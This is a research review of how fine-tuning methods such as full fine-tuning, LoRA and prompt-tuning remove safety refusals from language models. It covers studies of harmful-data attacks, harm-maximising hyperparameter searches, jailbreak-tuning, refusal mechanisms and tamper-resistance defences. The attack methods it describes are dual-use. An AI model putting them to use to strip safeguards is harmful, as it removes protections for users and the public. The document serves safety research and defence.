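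The advantage disappears when the reward favours harm. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei et al., 2025) found that, for the same computing budget, reinforcement learning with a harmful reward removed refusals more effectively than SFT on harmful answers and preserved more of the model's general ability. *Bait* (2026) reports that several concurrent studies also found harmful-reward reinforcement learning more destructive than harmful SFT. The tendency to preserve existing abilities is helpful when the task is harmless, but here it leaves an attacker with a more capable model.

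Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both attacks produced almost complete compliance with harmful requests. The SFT models lost more general ability and largely stopped recognising harmful requests as policy violations, whereas the reinforcement learning models still recognised them but complied anyway. When prompted to consider safety before answering, the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning went back to refusing, while the SFT version mostly continued to comply. On Llama, the prompt reduced harmfulness by about the same amount in both versions, so the difference between the objectives may depend on the model.

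## Do the differences remain when every method is tuned equally well?

Most comparisons of fine-tuning methods train every method at the same learning rate, or at the rate recommended in its software or an earlier paper. Either choice can mislead, because a rate that suits full fine-tuning may barely change a model trained with LoRA or IA3. That model may keep refusing harmful requests only because it has learned little. A safety ranking could then reflect how much each method changed the model, not how safe the method is.

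### One learning rate, different amounts of change

The first training step shows how this happens. With Adam, full fine-tuning changes every entry of a weight matrix by about the learning rate η. LoRA's update is (α/r)BA, and because B starts at zero, A has no gradient yet and only B moves, each of its entries by about η. LoRA software commonly draws the starting entries of A at random between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of columns. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, so the change in any one weight is at most

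(α/r) × r × η × (1/√k) = αη/√k

With α = 16 and k = 4,096, this is a quarter of η. The products also partly cancel, and at rank 4 a typical change is about a fourteenth of η. Later steps can be larger because A starts to change too. The size of a weight change is also only a rough guide to its effect on behaviour. Even so, if a researcher gives both methods the same learning rate, LoRA changes the weights much more slowly at first.

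The consequences for safety can be very large. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a defence called PATCHER, but it also reports attacks on an undefended version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had only ordinary safety training. The attacks fine-tuned this version on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table shows attack success, the share of harmful requests that drew a response that the judge gave its highest harmfulness score, averaged over three request sets.

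| Method | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 8.9% | 73.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.1% | 79.9% |

Testing only the lower rate would suggest that LoRA at rank 32 is almost harmless and that full fine-tuning destroys about half of the model's refusals. At the higher rate, the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 12. If LoRA ran at the higher rate and full fine-tuning at the lower, LoRA would look like the more dangerous method.

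Rank affected harmfulness far less than the learning rate did. Quadrupling the rank added 7.6 points at the lower learning rate and 6.4 at the higher one, while raising the learning rate fivefold added at least 65 points at either rank. Taraghi and colleagues instead found that models were safer at higher ranks, but they held α fixed, so their higher-rank updates were scaled by a smaller factor.

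Full fine-tuning was sensitive to its settings too. Attack success was 57.3% at a learning rate of 0.00002 and 70.2% at 0.0001, both lower than at 0.00005. It fell from 51.1% at a batch size of 4 to 37.4% at 8 and 31.9% at 16. With the Muon optimiser it was only 7.1%. This doesn't show that Muon is safer, because Muon scales its steps differently from Adam, so the same nominal learning rate can again mean a different amount of training.

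The exact percentages are uncertain because four other judges put the 51.1% result for full fine-tuning at between 13.5% and 21.6%. But the contrast between 1.3% and 67.5% is too large to result from a judge's leniency or strictness. The experiment covers only one small model and a dataset that is one-fifth harmful.

### Three ways to match the methods

The simplest approach is to use the same settings for every method. This takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and shows what happens when a developer switches methods and changes nothing else. But a method will look more harmful than it would if tuned well when the shared learning rate is too high for it, and less harmful when the rate is too low.

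The other two approaches search for settings separately for each method. One chooses them by task accuracy, as a careful developer would, and the other chooses the most harmful model whose loss of utility stays within a set limit, as an attacker would. Matching by accuracy works only if the original model cannot already do the task well, because otherwise a model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would also score well.

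How harmful a tuned model is can depend on whether it was tuned for accuracy or harmfulness. In the LoRA runs above, accuracy on GSM8K was 16.0% for both ranks at the lower learning rate, but 9.0% at rank 32 and 10.4% at rank 128 at the higher rate. A developer tuning for accuracy would pick the lower rate and get a model that complied with 1.3% or 8.9% of harmful requests, depending on the rank. An attacker willing to accept the loss of mathematical ability would pick the higher rate and get 67.5% or 73.9%.

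LoRA at the lower rate had probably not learned the mathematics as well as it could. On the model with the PATCHER defence, LoRA at rank 32 reached 16.6%, against 29.6% for full fine-tuning at the same rate. This is only indirect evidence about the undefended model, because the defence may have made low-rank training harder, but it fits the suspicion that a method can score well on safety by underfitting.

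### Full fine-tuning and LoRA under the same search

The TamperBench study by Hossain and colleagues is the largest comparison that takes the attacker's approach. It tests nine ways of tampering with each of 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and five of them have added defences.

For eight of the nine attacks, the researchers ran 40 trials on every model. A program called Optuna chose the settings for each trial based on the results of earlier trials. The search covered a thousandfold range of learning rates, training lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps, and different learning-rate schedules and chat formats. For LoRA, it also covered ranks from 8 to 64, with α set to twice the rank to keep the multiplier constant. Full fine-tuning and LoRA had the same range of learning rates, so the search could find a suitable rate for each.

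The researchers then kept the most harmful trial in which the model lost at most 10% of its starting MMLU-Pro accuracy. A model that started at 45%, for example, could fall to 40.5%. The table gives the resulting StrongREJECT scores, averaged over the models, for the six attacks that trained on harmful examples.

| Training data | Parameters trained | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, "competing objectives" framing | LoRA | 0.84 |
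| Harmful examples | Full | 0.82 |
| Harmful examples | LoRA | 0.81 |
| Harmful examples, "backdoor" framing | LoRA | 0.79 |
| Harmful examples, "style modulation" framing | LoRA | 0.76 |
| Harmful examples in French | Full | 0.76 |

The direct comparison is between the two rows without special framing or translation, which differ by 0.01. Selecting the best of 40 noisy trials could easily produce a gap of that size in either direction. So for an attacker with harmful data and time to search, choosing between training all the weights and training only LoRA matrices makes almost no difference on average.

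The wording of the training examples made more difference to harmfulness than the number of trainable parameters. The three framed attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds jailbreak-style wording to the training examples so that the model learns to comply when a prompt contains that wording. These three and one of the plain attacks all used LoRA, and their scores range from 0.76 to 0.84. The competing-objectives version was the most harmful of all the attacks on 14 of the 21 models.

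These near-identical scores may partly reflect a ceiling effect. Every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks, out of a maximum of 1. When every method removes nearly all refusals, the test can't show which would do so with less data or fewer steps. The utility measurement is also noisy, because the researchers used a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that scores 45%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points and the permitted loss is 4.5 points, so whether a trial meets the utility limit may sometimes depend on chance.

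The result also applies to only some models and methods. TamperBench includes no Gemma model, though Gemma 2 showed the largest gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. A search over settings might close that gap, but nobody has reported such a search.

TamperBench also leaves out IA3, prompt-tuning and P-tuning. Its closest equivalent to a prompt-based method is an embedding attack, which optimises artificial input vectors while the model is in use, without changing the weights. This attack had comparatively little effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, it was the only attack for which TamperBench did not search for better settings, because each run needed seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. Its weak results are therefore an example of the matching problem and are little evidence about prompt-based methods in general.

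### Larger models

Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 30 trials for each attack.

| Attack | Larger model | Score | 8B model from the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Harmful LoRA | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Competing objectives | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The harmful LoRA attacks on the larger models used 64 examples, compared with 1,350 for the smaller ones, and a shorter search. They still did at least as much damage, which suggests that size gives no protection against LoRA. Part of the increase in scores may come from the larger models' greater ability, since StrongREJECT also scores the quality of the answers. The researchers did not run full fine-tuning on these two models, so they did not test whether the two methods remain nearly equal above 8 billion parameters.

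### Worst-case settings on harmless data

The remaining two attacks in TamperBench used no harmful examples. The researchers trained each model on 1,350 passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. Both attacks raised harmfulness with little loss of ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harmfulness score averaged 0.35 across these two attacks, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

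The 0.35 is the most harmful of the search's 40 results, so it indicates how much damage harmless data can do when settings are chosen to maximize harm. It doesn't estimate what would happen to an ordinary developer training on novels, who has no reason to choose settings that way. It is also unclear whether the models learned anything from the novels, because the only test of utility covered general knowledge and reasoning.

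### How far careful settings can reduce the damage

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested how much of the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data good settings could prevent. They fine-tuned Llama models on three general instruction datasets, Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps well, they cut the share of unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% while maintaining utility. They conclude that poor optimisation choices often cause the safety loss that others had attributed to fine-tuning itself.

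All three settings affect how far the weights move from their initial values. In the Llama 2 experiment on Alpaca, a smaller batch size meant more steps and more harm, which is consistent with this account.

Kim and colleagues identified unsafe responses by keyword matching, which can misclassify safe answers as unsafe, so some of the remaining 5% may be safe. The fall from 16% to 5% is more informative than either figure alone, although it could partly reflect changes in how the models phrase their refusals.

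The report that utility held up makes it less likely that the safer models had just learned less. It does not rule this out, because chat models can already follow general instructions and may score well after learning very little.

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to limit the damage by averaging the weights during training. An exponential moving average combines the model's weights at successive steps:

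θ̄ₜ = βθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

Here θₜ is the set of weights after step t, θ̄ₜ is the average, and β is a constant slightly below 1. In the standard form, the average starts at the original weights, and their share of it after t steps is βᵗ. If β is 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps but less than 1% after 5,000. Averaging also smooths out movements that later steps reverse.

The researchers report that this technique preserved safety better than existing approaches that need additional safety data. They say it makes the training path more stable and retains the original model's safety properties. A developer could combine it with different choices of trainable parameters, which is another reason to treat optimiser settings as part of the fine-tuning method. Given the arithmetic above, researchers could check whether the benefit lasts through long training runs, when the original weights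 have almost vanished from the average.

### When the data are harmless but unusual

Settings and data can also interact. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless examples that influence the model unusually strongly. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests from 1 to 5. The original model averaged 1.18. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples left it at 1.13, but training on 100 selected ones raised it to 3.47.

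With the selected data, harmfulness leveled off at learning rates above about 0.00005. Guan and colleagues suggest using a lower rate as a simple way to reduce the damage. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result and with the effect of the learning rate in the Llama 2 experiment.

The effect of batch size was less regular. With the 100 selected examples alone, harmfulness tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. When the researchers mixed a small share of selected examples into a dataset of 2,000, smaller batches made models substantially more harmful. They point out that developers with little computing power, who often have to use small batches, may face a higher risk. Using larger batches is therefore reasonable for ordinary datasets but may not reduce harmfulness with very small ones.

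A higher learning rate did not always make a model more harmful. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues took models that the selected examples had already made harmful and trained them further on 2,000 ordinary ones. Most of the harmfulness remained, but when the new examples were clinical questions and answers, higher learning rates reduced it more than lower ones did, probably because they undid more of the earlier training. A higher learning rate seems to amplify whatever change the data produce, which in a safety-aligned model is often a loss of refusals.

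### Why did Taraghi and colleagues find settings secondary?

Taraghi and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither the learning rate nor the number of epochs had a consistent effect on safety when they fine-tuned on harmless data. They describe such settings as secondary to the PEFT method and the starting model. Their two learning rates were 0.00002 and 0.001, ten times as far apart as the two in the PATCHER table, so a large effect should have been easy to see.

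The data are an obvious difference. One-fifth of the examples in the PATCHER attack were harmful, so a higher learning rate taught the model to comply more thoroughly, whereas training harder on UltraFeedback's highly rated answers need not weaken refusals. Harmful examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kim and colleagues found that training settings had large effects with harmless data too. The kind of harmless data may matter, since Alpaca and Dolly have repeatedly done more damage than other datasets in this literature.

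Averaging may also have hidden the effect of learning rate. LoRA and IA3 tended to make Taraghi and colleagues' models slightly safer, while prompt-tuning and P-tuning tended to make them less safe. Suppose one method raises safety by 4 points, another lowers it by 4, and a higher learning rate doubles both changes. The average change is zero at both rates, so a test on the pooled results would find no effect. The study has few results for checking this, since at most 28 combinations of model, PEFT method and objective appear at both rates.

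The exclusions probably reduced the measured effect further. The ten models that failed to produce valid probabilities were mostly trained at the high rate or with particular combinations of method and dataset, and the 19 outliers had lost up to 85% of their utility. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of models that people might use, but it removed some of the runs in which the settings mattered most. Taraghi and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated the worst losses of safety.

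The average safety scores barely differed between the two learning rates, but the lower rate tended to cause smaller losses on the fairness questions, mainly on those that do not give enough information to answer.

The shared learning rates may have left IA3 almost untrained and suited soft prompts badly, which also limits what the ranking of methods shows. The finding that the PEFT method matters more than the settings could therefore be partly an effect of settings that suited some methods better than others.

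TamperBench cannot settle this, because it searched over settings only for full fine-tuning and LoRA, a comparison that Taraghi and colleagues did not make. The missing experiment would compare LoRA, IA3, prompt-tuning and P-tuning at equal accuracy on a new harmless task, after an equally thorough search for each method's best settings. It would also need to report the learning rate's effect for each method and count the failed runs.

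## Why would one method erode safety more than another?

When an attacker has harmful data and time to search for settings, full fine-tuning and LoRA remove refusals about equally well. In other conditions the methods differ, and which one erodes safety most depends on the model and the data. Several proposed mechanisms could explain these differences, but most of the experiments behind them test only one or two methods, so using the mechanisms to rank methods is partly inference.

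### Safety may occupy only a few directions

A weight matrix with 4,096 columns can change in thousands of independent directions. If refusals depend on only a few of them, a low-rank update like LoRA's is enough to remove the refusals. LoRA should then erode safety about as much as full fine-tuning does, and raising its rank should make little difference.

Two studies measured this for updates that add safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. LoRA at rank 1 made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and it preserved more of their ability in mathematics, science and coding. Full fine-tuning spread its changes across many more directions. Its updates to the 14-billion-parameter model had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is the sum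 of an update's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, so it is close to 1 when one direction dominates.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did the same with instruction-tuned models in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. On Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 40% to 8% and lowered mathematics accuracy by one point. Full fine-tuning on the same safety data cut the success rate to almost zero but lowered accuracy by 11 points. They also compared the main directions of each update with those of the original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, where 1 means the same direction. LoRA had therefore added refusals while barely changing the directions that the model's other abilities rely on most.

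Adding safety differs from losing it, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman distinguish their setting from fine-tuning a model that is already safe. They also found that LoRA lost its advantage on an instruction-tuned model, which conflicts with the results of Mou and colleagues. Still, if a rank-1 update made a model safe, subtracting it would restore the original model, so a rank-1 update that removes the safety must exist. Ordinary training may not find that update, and most commercial models got their safety training in other ways.

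In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four safety-aligned models with LoRA on 5 to 100 harmful examples, split each update into its singular directions and deleted the two largest. Wherever this attack had worked, the deletion made the models refuse 76% to 100% of harmful requests again. Deleting two random directions never brought refusals above 26%, but this was not an equal test because the random directions carried less of the update.

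How well the repair worked depended on the training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate after short training of the attention matrices alone, 74% when LoRA also covered the feed-forward matrices, and 35% after longer training. When the researchers made the attack spread its changes evenly over LoRA's 16 directions, the repair restored nothing. So two directions can account for most of the damage, but they don't always. The evenly spread update still had a rank of only 16, which fits the broader claim that a low-rank update is enough to cause the damage.

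This explanation doesn't account well for IA3, which multiplies each row of a matrix W by the matching entry of a trained vector l. This changes the matrix by diag(l − 1)W, which can have a very high rank even though l has only a few thousand entries. IA3's mild effect on safety must therefore have another cause, such as too low a learning rate.

### Why harmless training would reach those directions

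If safety depends on a few directions among billions, training on an unrelated task should mostly miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of why it does not. For a small weight change Δθ, they approximate the loss of safety as

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the probabilities of the model's safe answers. A few directions have large values in F, and movement along them is costly.

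Training may start almost perpendicular to these directions, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can turn the path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. At that rate, doubling the length of a short run would multiply the damage by 16, which could look like a sudden collapse.

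Springer and colleagues confirmed that F is concentrated in few directions. They did not measure the curvature term, which they say takes too much computation, so the t⁴ law is still theoretical. They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two small models. The table shows average harmfulness on AdvBench, scored from 1 to 5 by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
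|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

On Qwen, the two methods did similar damage. On Llama, LoRA left the model almost unchanged after training on harmless data, but did more damage than full fine-tuning after training on the harmful examples and the financial advice. A simple count of directions does not predict this reversal. LoRA may have scored low on the harmless data because it learned less from them.

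The researchers also measured how much each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, this overlap separated most of the risky datasets from the safe ones, but under LoRA it did not. They suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that an analysis of the original model doesn't capture. If so, the two methods may weaken safety in different ways even when their harmfulness scores are similar.

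### Refusal may depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the HEx-PHI requests. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of them. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. Conversely, as they supplied more opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-aligned models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

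They then tracked Llama-2-7B-Chat during full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The loss and gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's probabilities changed most there. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

On this account, a fine-tuning method affects safety only through its effect on those opening tokens. That helps explain why methods that train very few parameters can do so much damage, since changing how an answer starts is a small task. It could also explain some of the damage from harmless data, because the answers in instruction datasets such as Alpaca start helping at once and train the model to do the same. The training objective should matter too. On Gemma 2, ORPO penalised refusals directly and removed them, while SFT at the same LoRA rank mostly did not. A lack of trainable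 directions therefore cannot explain why SFT left most refusals in place.

How much of a model's safety lies in the opening of its answers depends on how its developer trained it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a staged version of safety training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the staged version suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. The ranking of fine-tuning methods might differ for models whose safety extends further into an answer, but the comparison did not include a range of methods.

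A harmful opening also does not erase the model's internal signs that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. They are easiest to detect when researchers interrupt the answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model can apparently represent a text as harmful and still continue it.

### Safety may sit in particular layers

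If refusals depend on certain layers, a method should do more harm when it can change those layers, and a developer could protect a model by placing the adapter in other layers. Some evidence from safety training supports this. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that updating 16 middle layers was often sufficient, while updating early or late layers worked less well.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on six safety-aligned models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After attacking each model with LoRA, they ran the original and the damaged version on the same text. They overwrote the damaged model's internal state with the original's at a single layer, varying which layer they chose. Overwriting an early layer changed almost nothing, but at a certain depth refusals returned abruptly. On Llama-3.1-8B this happened at about layer 15 of 32. Across the six models, after training on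 100 harmful examples, the depth ranged from 47% to 81% of the way through the network.

The researchers then froze every layer up to roughly that depth and repeated the attack. With 100 harmful examples, refusals still fell to 4% or less in all six models. On Llama, the depth at which the original state restored refusals moved up to layers 27 and 28. Training had produced the same behaviour by changing the unfrozen layers. Full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen gave the same result, so the effect was not specific to LoRA.

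In all six models, freezing did lower the share of responses that Llama Guard rated unsafe. For OLMo-2-13B, the share fell from at least 89% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the new responses repeated the request and then said it was illegal or unethical. These answers no longer opened with a refusal but were still safe, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the first-token explanation.

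The amount of harmful data also mattered. After an attack with five harmful examples, Llama with its lower layers frozen still refused 91% to 96% of requests, compared with 16% to 24% when the same number of upper layers were frozen and 5% or less with no freezing. With 25 examples, the protection from freezing the lower layers collapsed.

Attacks could succeed even when only four layers were trainable. Training only the lowest four cut refusal rates to 32% or less in every model. Refusals nearly disappeared in most models when only the top four were trained, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57% to 69% of requests. LLaMA-Adapter fits this pattern because it acts only in the upper layers, yet training it on harmful data removed most of Llama 2's refusals.

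Adapter placement can therefore affect how quickly a model loses its refusals, but it gives little protection against sustained harmful training. The experiments used only SFT on one harmful dataset. Placement could matter more with harmless data, because a model can fit such data without becoming willing to help with crimes.

### Distance from the original weights

Another possibility is that the method hardly matters and a model loses its safety once its weights have moved far enough. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four chat models by adding random changes of increasing size to their weights. Small changes left safety intact, but beyond a certain size safety dropped almost all at once, whereas general ability declined gradually. They call the safe region a "safety basin".

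They also fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its weights moved further from the starting point with each epoch until the model left the basin, after which it complied with 95.4% of 520 harmful requests. Adding 100 safe examples to the training data kept compliance at 0.2%, even over twice as many epochs, so more training alone is not enough to push a model out of the basin.

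The basin's shape may explain why starting models differ in how much safety they lose. Of the four models, Llama-3-8B had the widest average safety margin under random changes, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. This agrees with Taraghi and colleagues' finding that Llama-3-8B's safety changed little and Mistral's varied most. An explanation based on distance is also consistent with the strong effects of learning rate and the number of training steps.

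However, the distance the weights move does not fully explain the loss of safety. Lee and colleagues found that an attack that spread its changes evenly moved Llama's weights only about 0.23 units per adapted matrix, compared with 0.61 for the standard attack. Both attacks left the model refusing 2% of requests or fewer.

The direction of the weight change evidently matters too. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that random directions are nearly perpendicular to the path of fine-tuning, so a basin that is wide in random directions may be narrow in the direction of training. *AsFT* (2025) reports that a model stayed safe under much larger changes along the line between its unaligned and aligned weights than along harmful directions perpendicular to that line. Some defences therefore remove the harmful part of an update.

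Weight distance also cannot explain how prompt-based methods affect safety. They leave the original weights unchanged, so the distance is zero whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Trained prompts bypass intact weights

Prompt-based methods may weaken safety by giving the unchanged network an input unlike anything in its safety training. The effect is easiest to see in prefix-tuning. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) shows that the output of each attention head becomes

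(1 − λ) Attn(Q, K, V) + λ Attn(Q, K′, V′)

where Q, K and V are the ordinary queries, keys and values, and K′ and V′ belong to the trained prefix. λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The original calculation is still there, but it counts for less and the prefix adds something new to it.

The share of attention that a prefix receives depends on its length relative to the request. If every position received equal attention, 20 prefix vectors would receive half of it with a 20-token request but only 5% with a 380-token one. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that longer prefixes changed a model's attention patterns more. This conflicts with an earlier theoretical claim by Petrov and colleagues that a prefix can only add a bias to the output.

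If harm grows with the prompt's influence, training more vectors should increase harm. Taraghi and colleagues found that more vectors led to more harm with prompt-tuning but less with P-tuning, so the explanation fits only one of the two methods it was meant to cover.

Any explanation also has to account for why prefix-tuning on harmful data has only a weak effect, and the limits of prompt-based methods may help. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for some transformers, no soft prompt of any length can fit a certain training set of two examples, although changing the feed-forward weights can. A method that cannot easily learn new answers will be poor at learning harmful ones, but it can still disturb existing behaviour. Prompt-based methods would then be of little use to an attacker but still risky for a developer training on harmless data. The proof concerns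 what a prompt can represent in specially constructed cases, so it is only suggestive about chat models.

Li and Liang expected that leaving a model's weights intact would be an advantage. In their writing tests, prefix-tuning generalised better than full fine-tuning to unfamiliar topics, but they left the reason as an open question. This result may not carry over to safety, because preserving what a model knows does not ensure that a new input will still trigger its refusals.

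### Refusing is separate from producing harm

These explanations cover how a model stops refusing, but not where its harmful answers then come from. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that produce those answers. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, then zeroed the contributing weights, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

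Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights (40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. The models kept most of their general ability, but they followed instructions less well and refused too often. Removing weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech, so different harms share part of a mechanism.

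This mechanism is largely separate from refusal, since the researchers could impair either one and leave the other intact. Refusal depended on a few consecutive layers, while the production of harmful answers was spread more widely. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful.

If a model can already produce harmful answers, fine-tuning only has to stop it from refusing, which would explain why such different methods succeed with so little training. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers too, although some had the form of a harmful answer but no usable content. Rebuilding the mechanism may be harder than switching off refusals, so testing pruned models could show differences between methods that don't appear in ordinary models.

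The results do not extend directly to emergent misalignment. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers did not prevent it, but pruning a different small set did. A separate mechanism may therefore explain why LoRA spread misalignment from insecure code more than full fine-tuning did.

### Which explanations fit the observed orderings?

LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful data erode safety almost equally, which fits the low-rank and first-token explanations best. Removing refusals seems to be a small change that both methods can make easily. Distance explains much of the effect of training settings, if it includes direction. Layer location helps explain light attacks but not heavy ones. Input shift is the only one of the five explanations that treats prompt-based methods as a separate case, but the P-tuning results contradict its simplest form. Poor training at unsuitable settings could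 also produce the same ranking.

These explanations are compatible. For example, a low-rank update in the middle layers could be what changes the first few tokens. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train one safety-aligned model with full fine-tuning, LoRA at several ranks and positions, IA3 and prefix-tuning, on both harmful and harmless data. At many points in each run, they would record the harmfulness rate, the size of the weight change, its overlap with the sensitive directions, and the change in the model's probabilities at the first few tokens of its answers to harmful requests.

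They could then plot harmfulness against each measure. If the curves for the weight-changing methods coincide when plotted against the size of the weight change, distance is the main cause. If they coincide only when plotted against overlap, the main cause is direction. If all the curves, including the one for prefix-tuning, coincide when plotted against the change in the first tokens, the method matters mainly through its effect on how an answer begins. The input-shift explanation predicts that the prefix-tuned model's refusals return as requests grow longer and the prefix loses influence, which they could check by testing the model on short and long versions of the same requests.

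## Which defences for language models work across fine-tuning methods?

A defence can act on, for example, the released weights, the training procedure or the weight change that fine-tuning produces. The fine-tuning method limits which defences can be used, because a defence that acts on weight changes can't repair a model whose weights never changed.

Huang and colleagues sort defences mainly by when they apply. Some change the safety training before the model's release, some change the later fine-tuning, and some repair the model afterwards. They require that a defended model stay safe after enough fine-tuning steps to learn the customer's task, and that it perform that task about as well as it would without the defence.

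The timing of a defence also determines who has to cooperate. The provider of a hosted service controls the algorithm and settings, so it can use all three kinds of defence. With open weights, whoever downloads the model controls fine-tuning and everything after it. Hossain and colleagues point out that the original developer cannot enforce a defence at either of those stages. Only defences built in before release can hinder an attacker, although honest developers who fine-tune the model may still choose to use the others.

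### Defences built in before release

Vaccine targets the hidden embeddings, which are the vectors that a network computes inside its layers. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model, its embeddings for the safety-training examples moved further from their original values as the share of harmful data rose. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep refusing while the embeddings are under disturbance:

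min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_align(θ, δ)

At each step, the algorithm finds the disturbance δ, up to size ρ, that most increases the loss on safe answers. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss under that disturbance.

Booster simulates one step of an attack instead. Its loss is

L = L_align(θ) + λ[L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)]

where L_h is the loss on harmful answers and θ′ is the set of weights after one simulated step of harmful training. The bracket measures how much progress an attacker would make in that step. Training makes it smaller, so each real harmful step should teach the model less.

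TAR simulates a longer attack. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on harmful data, for 64 steps in the published recipe for refusals. An outer loop measures how strongly the attacked model still prefers refusals at points during the attack, and updates the original weights to strengthen that preference. Another loss term preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

Hossain and colleagues tested seven pre-release defences: Booster, TAR, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers. They applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with the settings from its original paper. They then searched for the most harmful attack settings, as in their main experiments, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

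Most of the defences made almost no difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average StrongREJECT score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing among ten options, and attacks still raised these models' average harmfulness score to at least 0.70.

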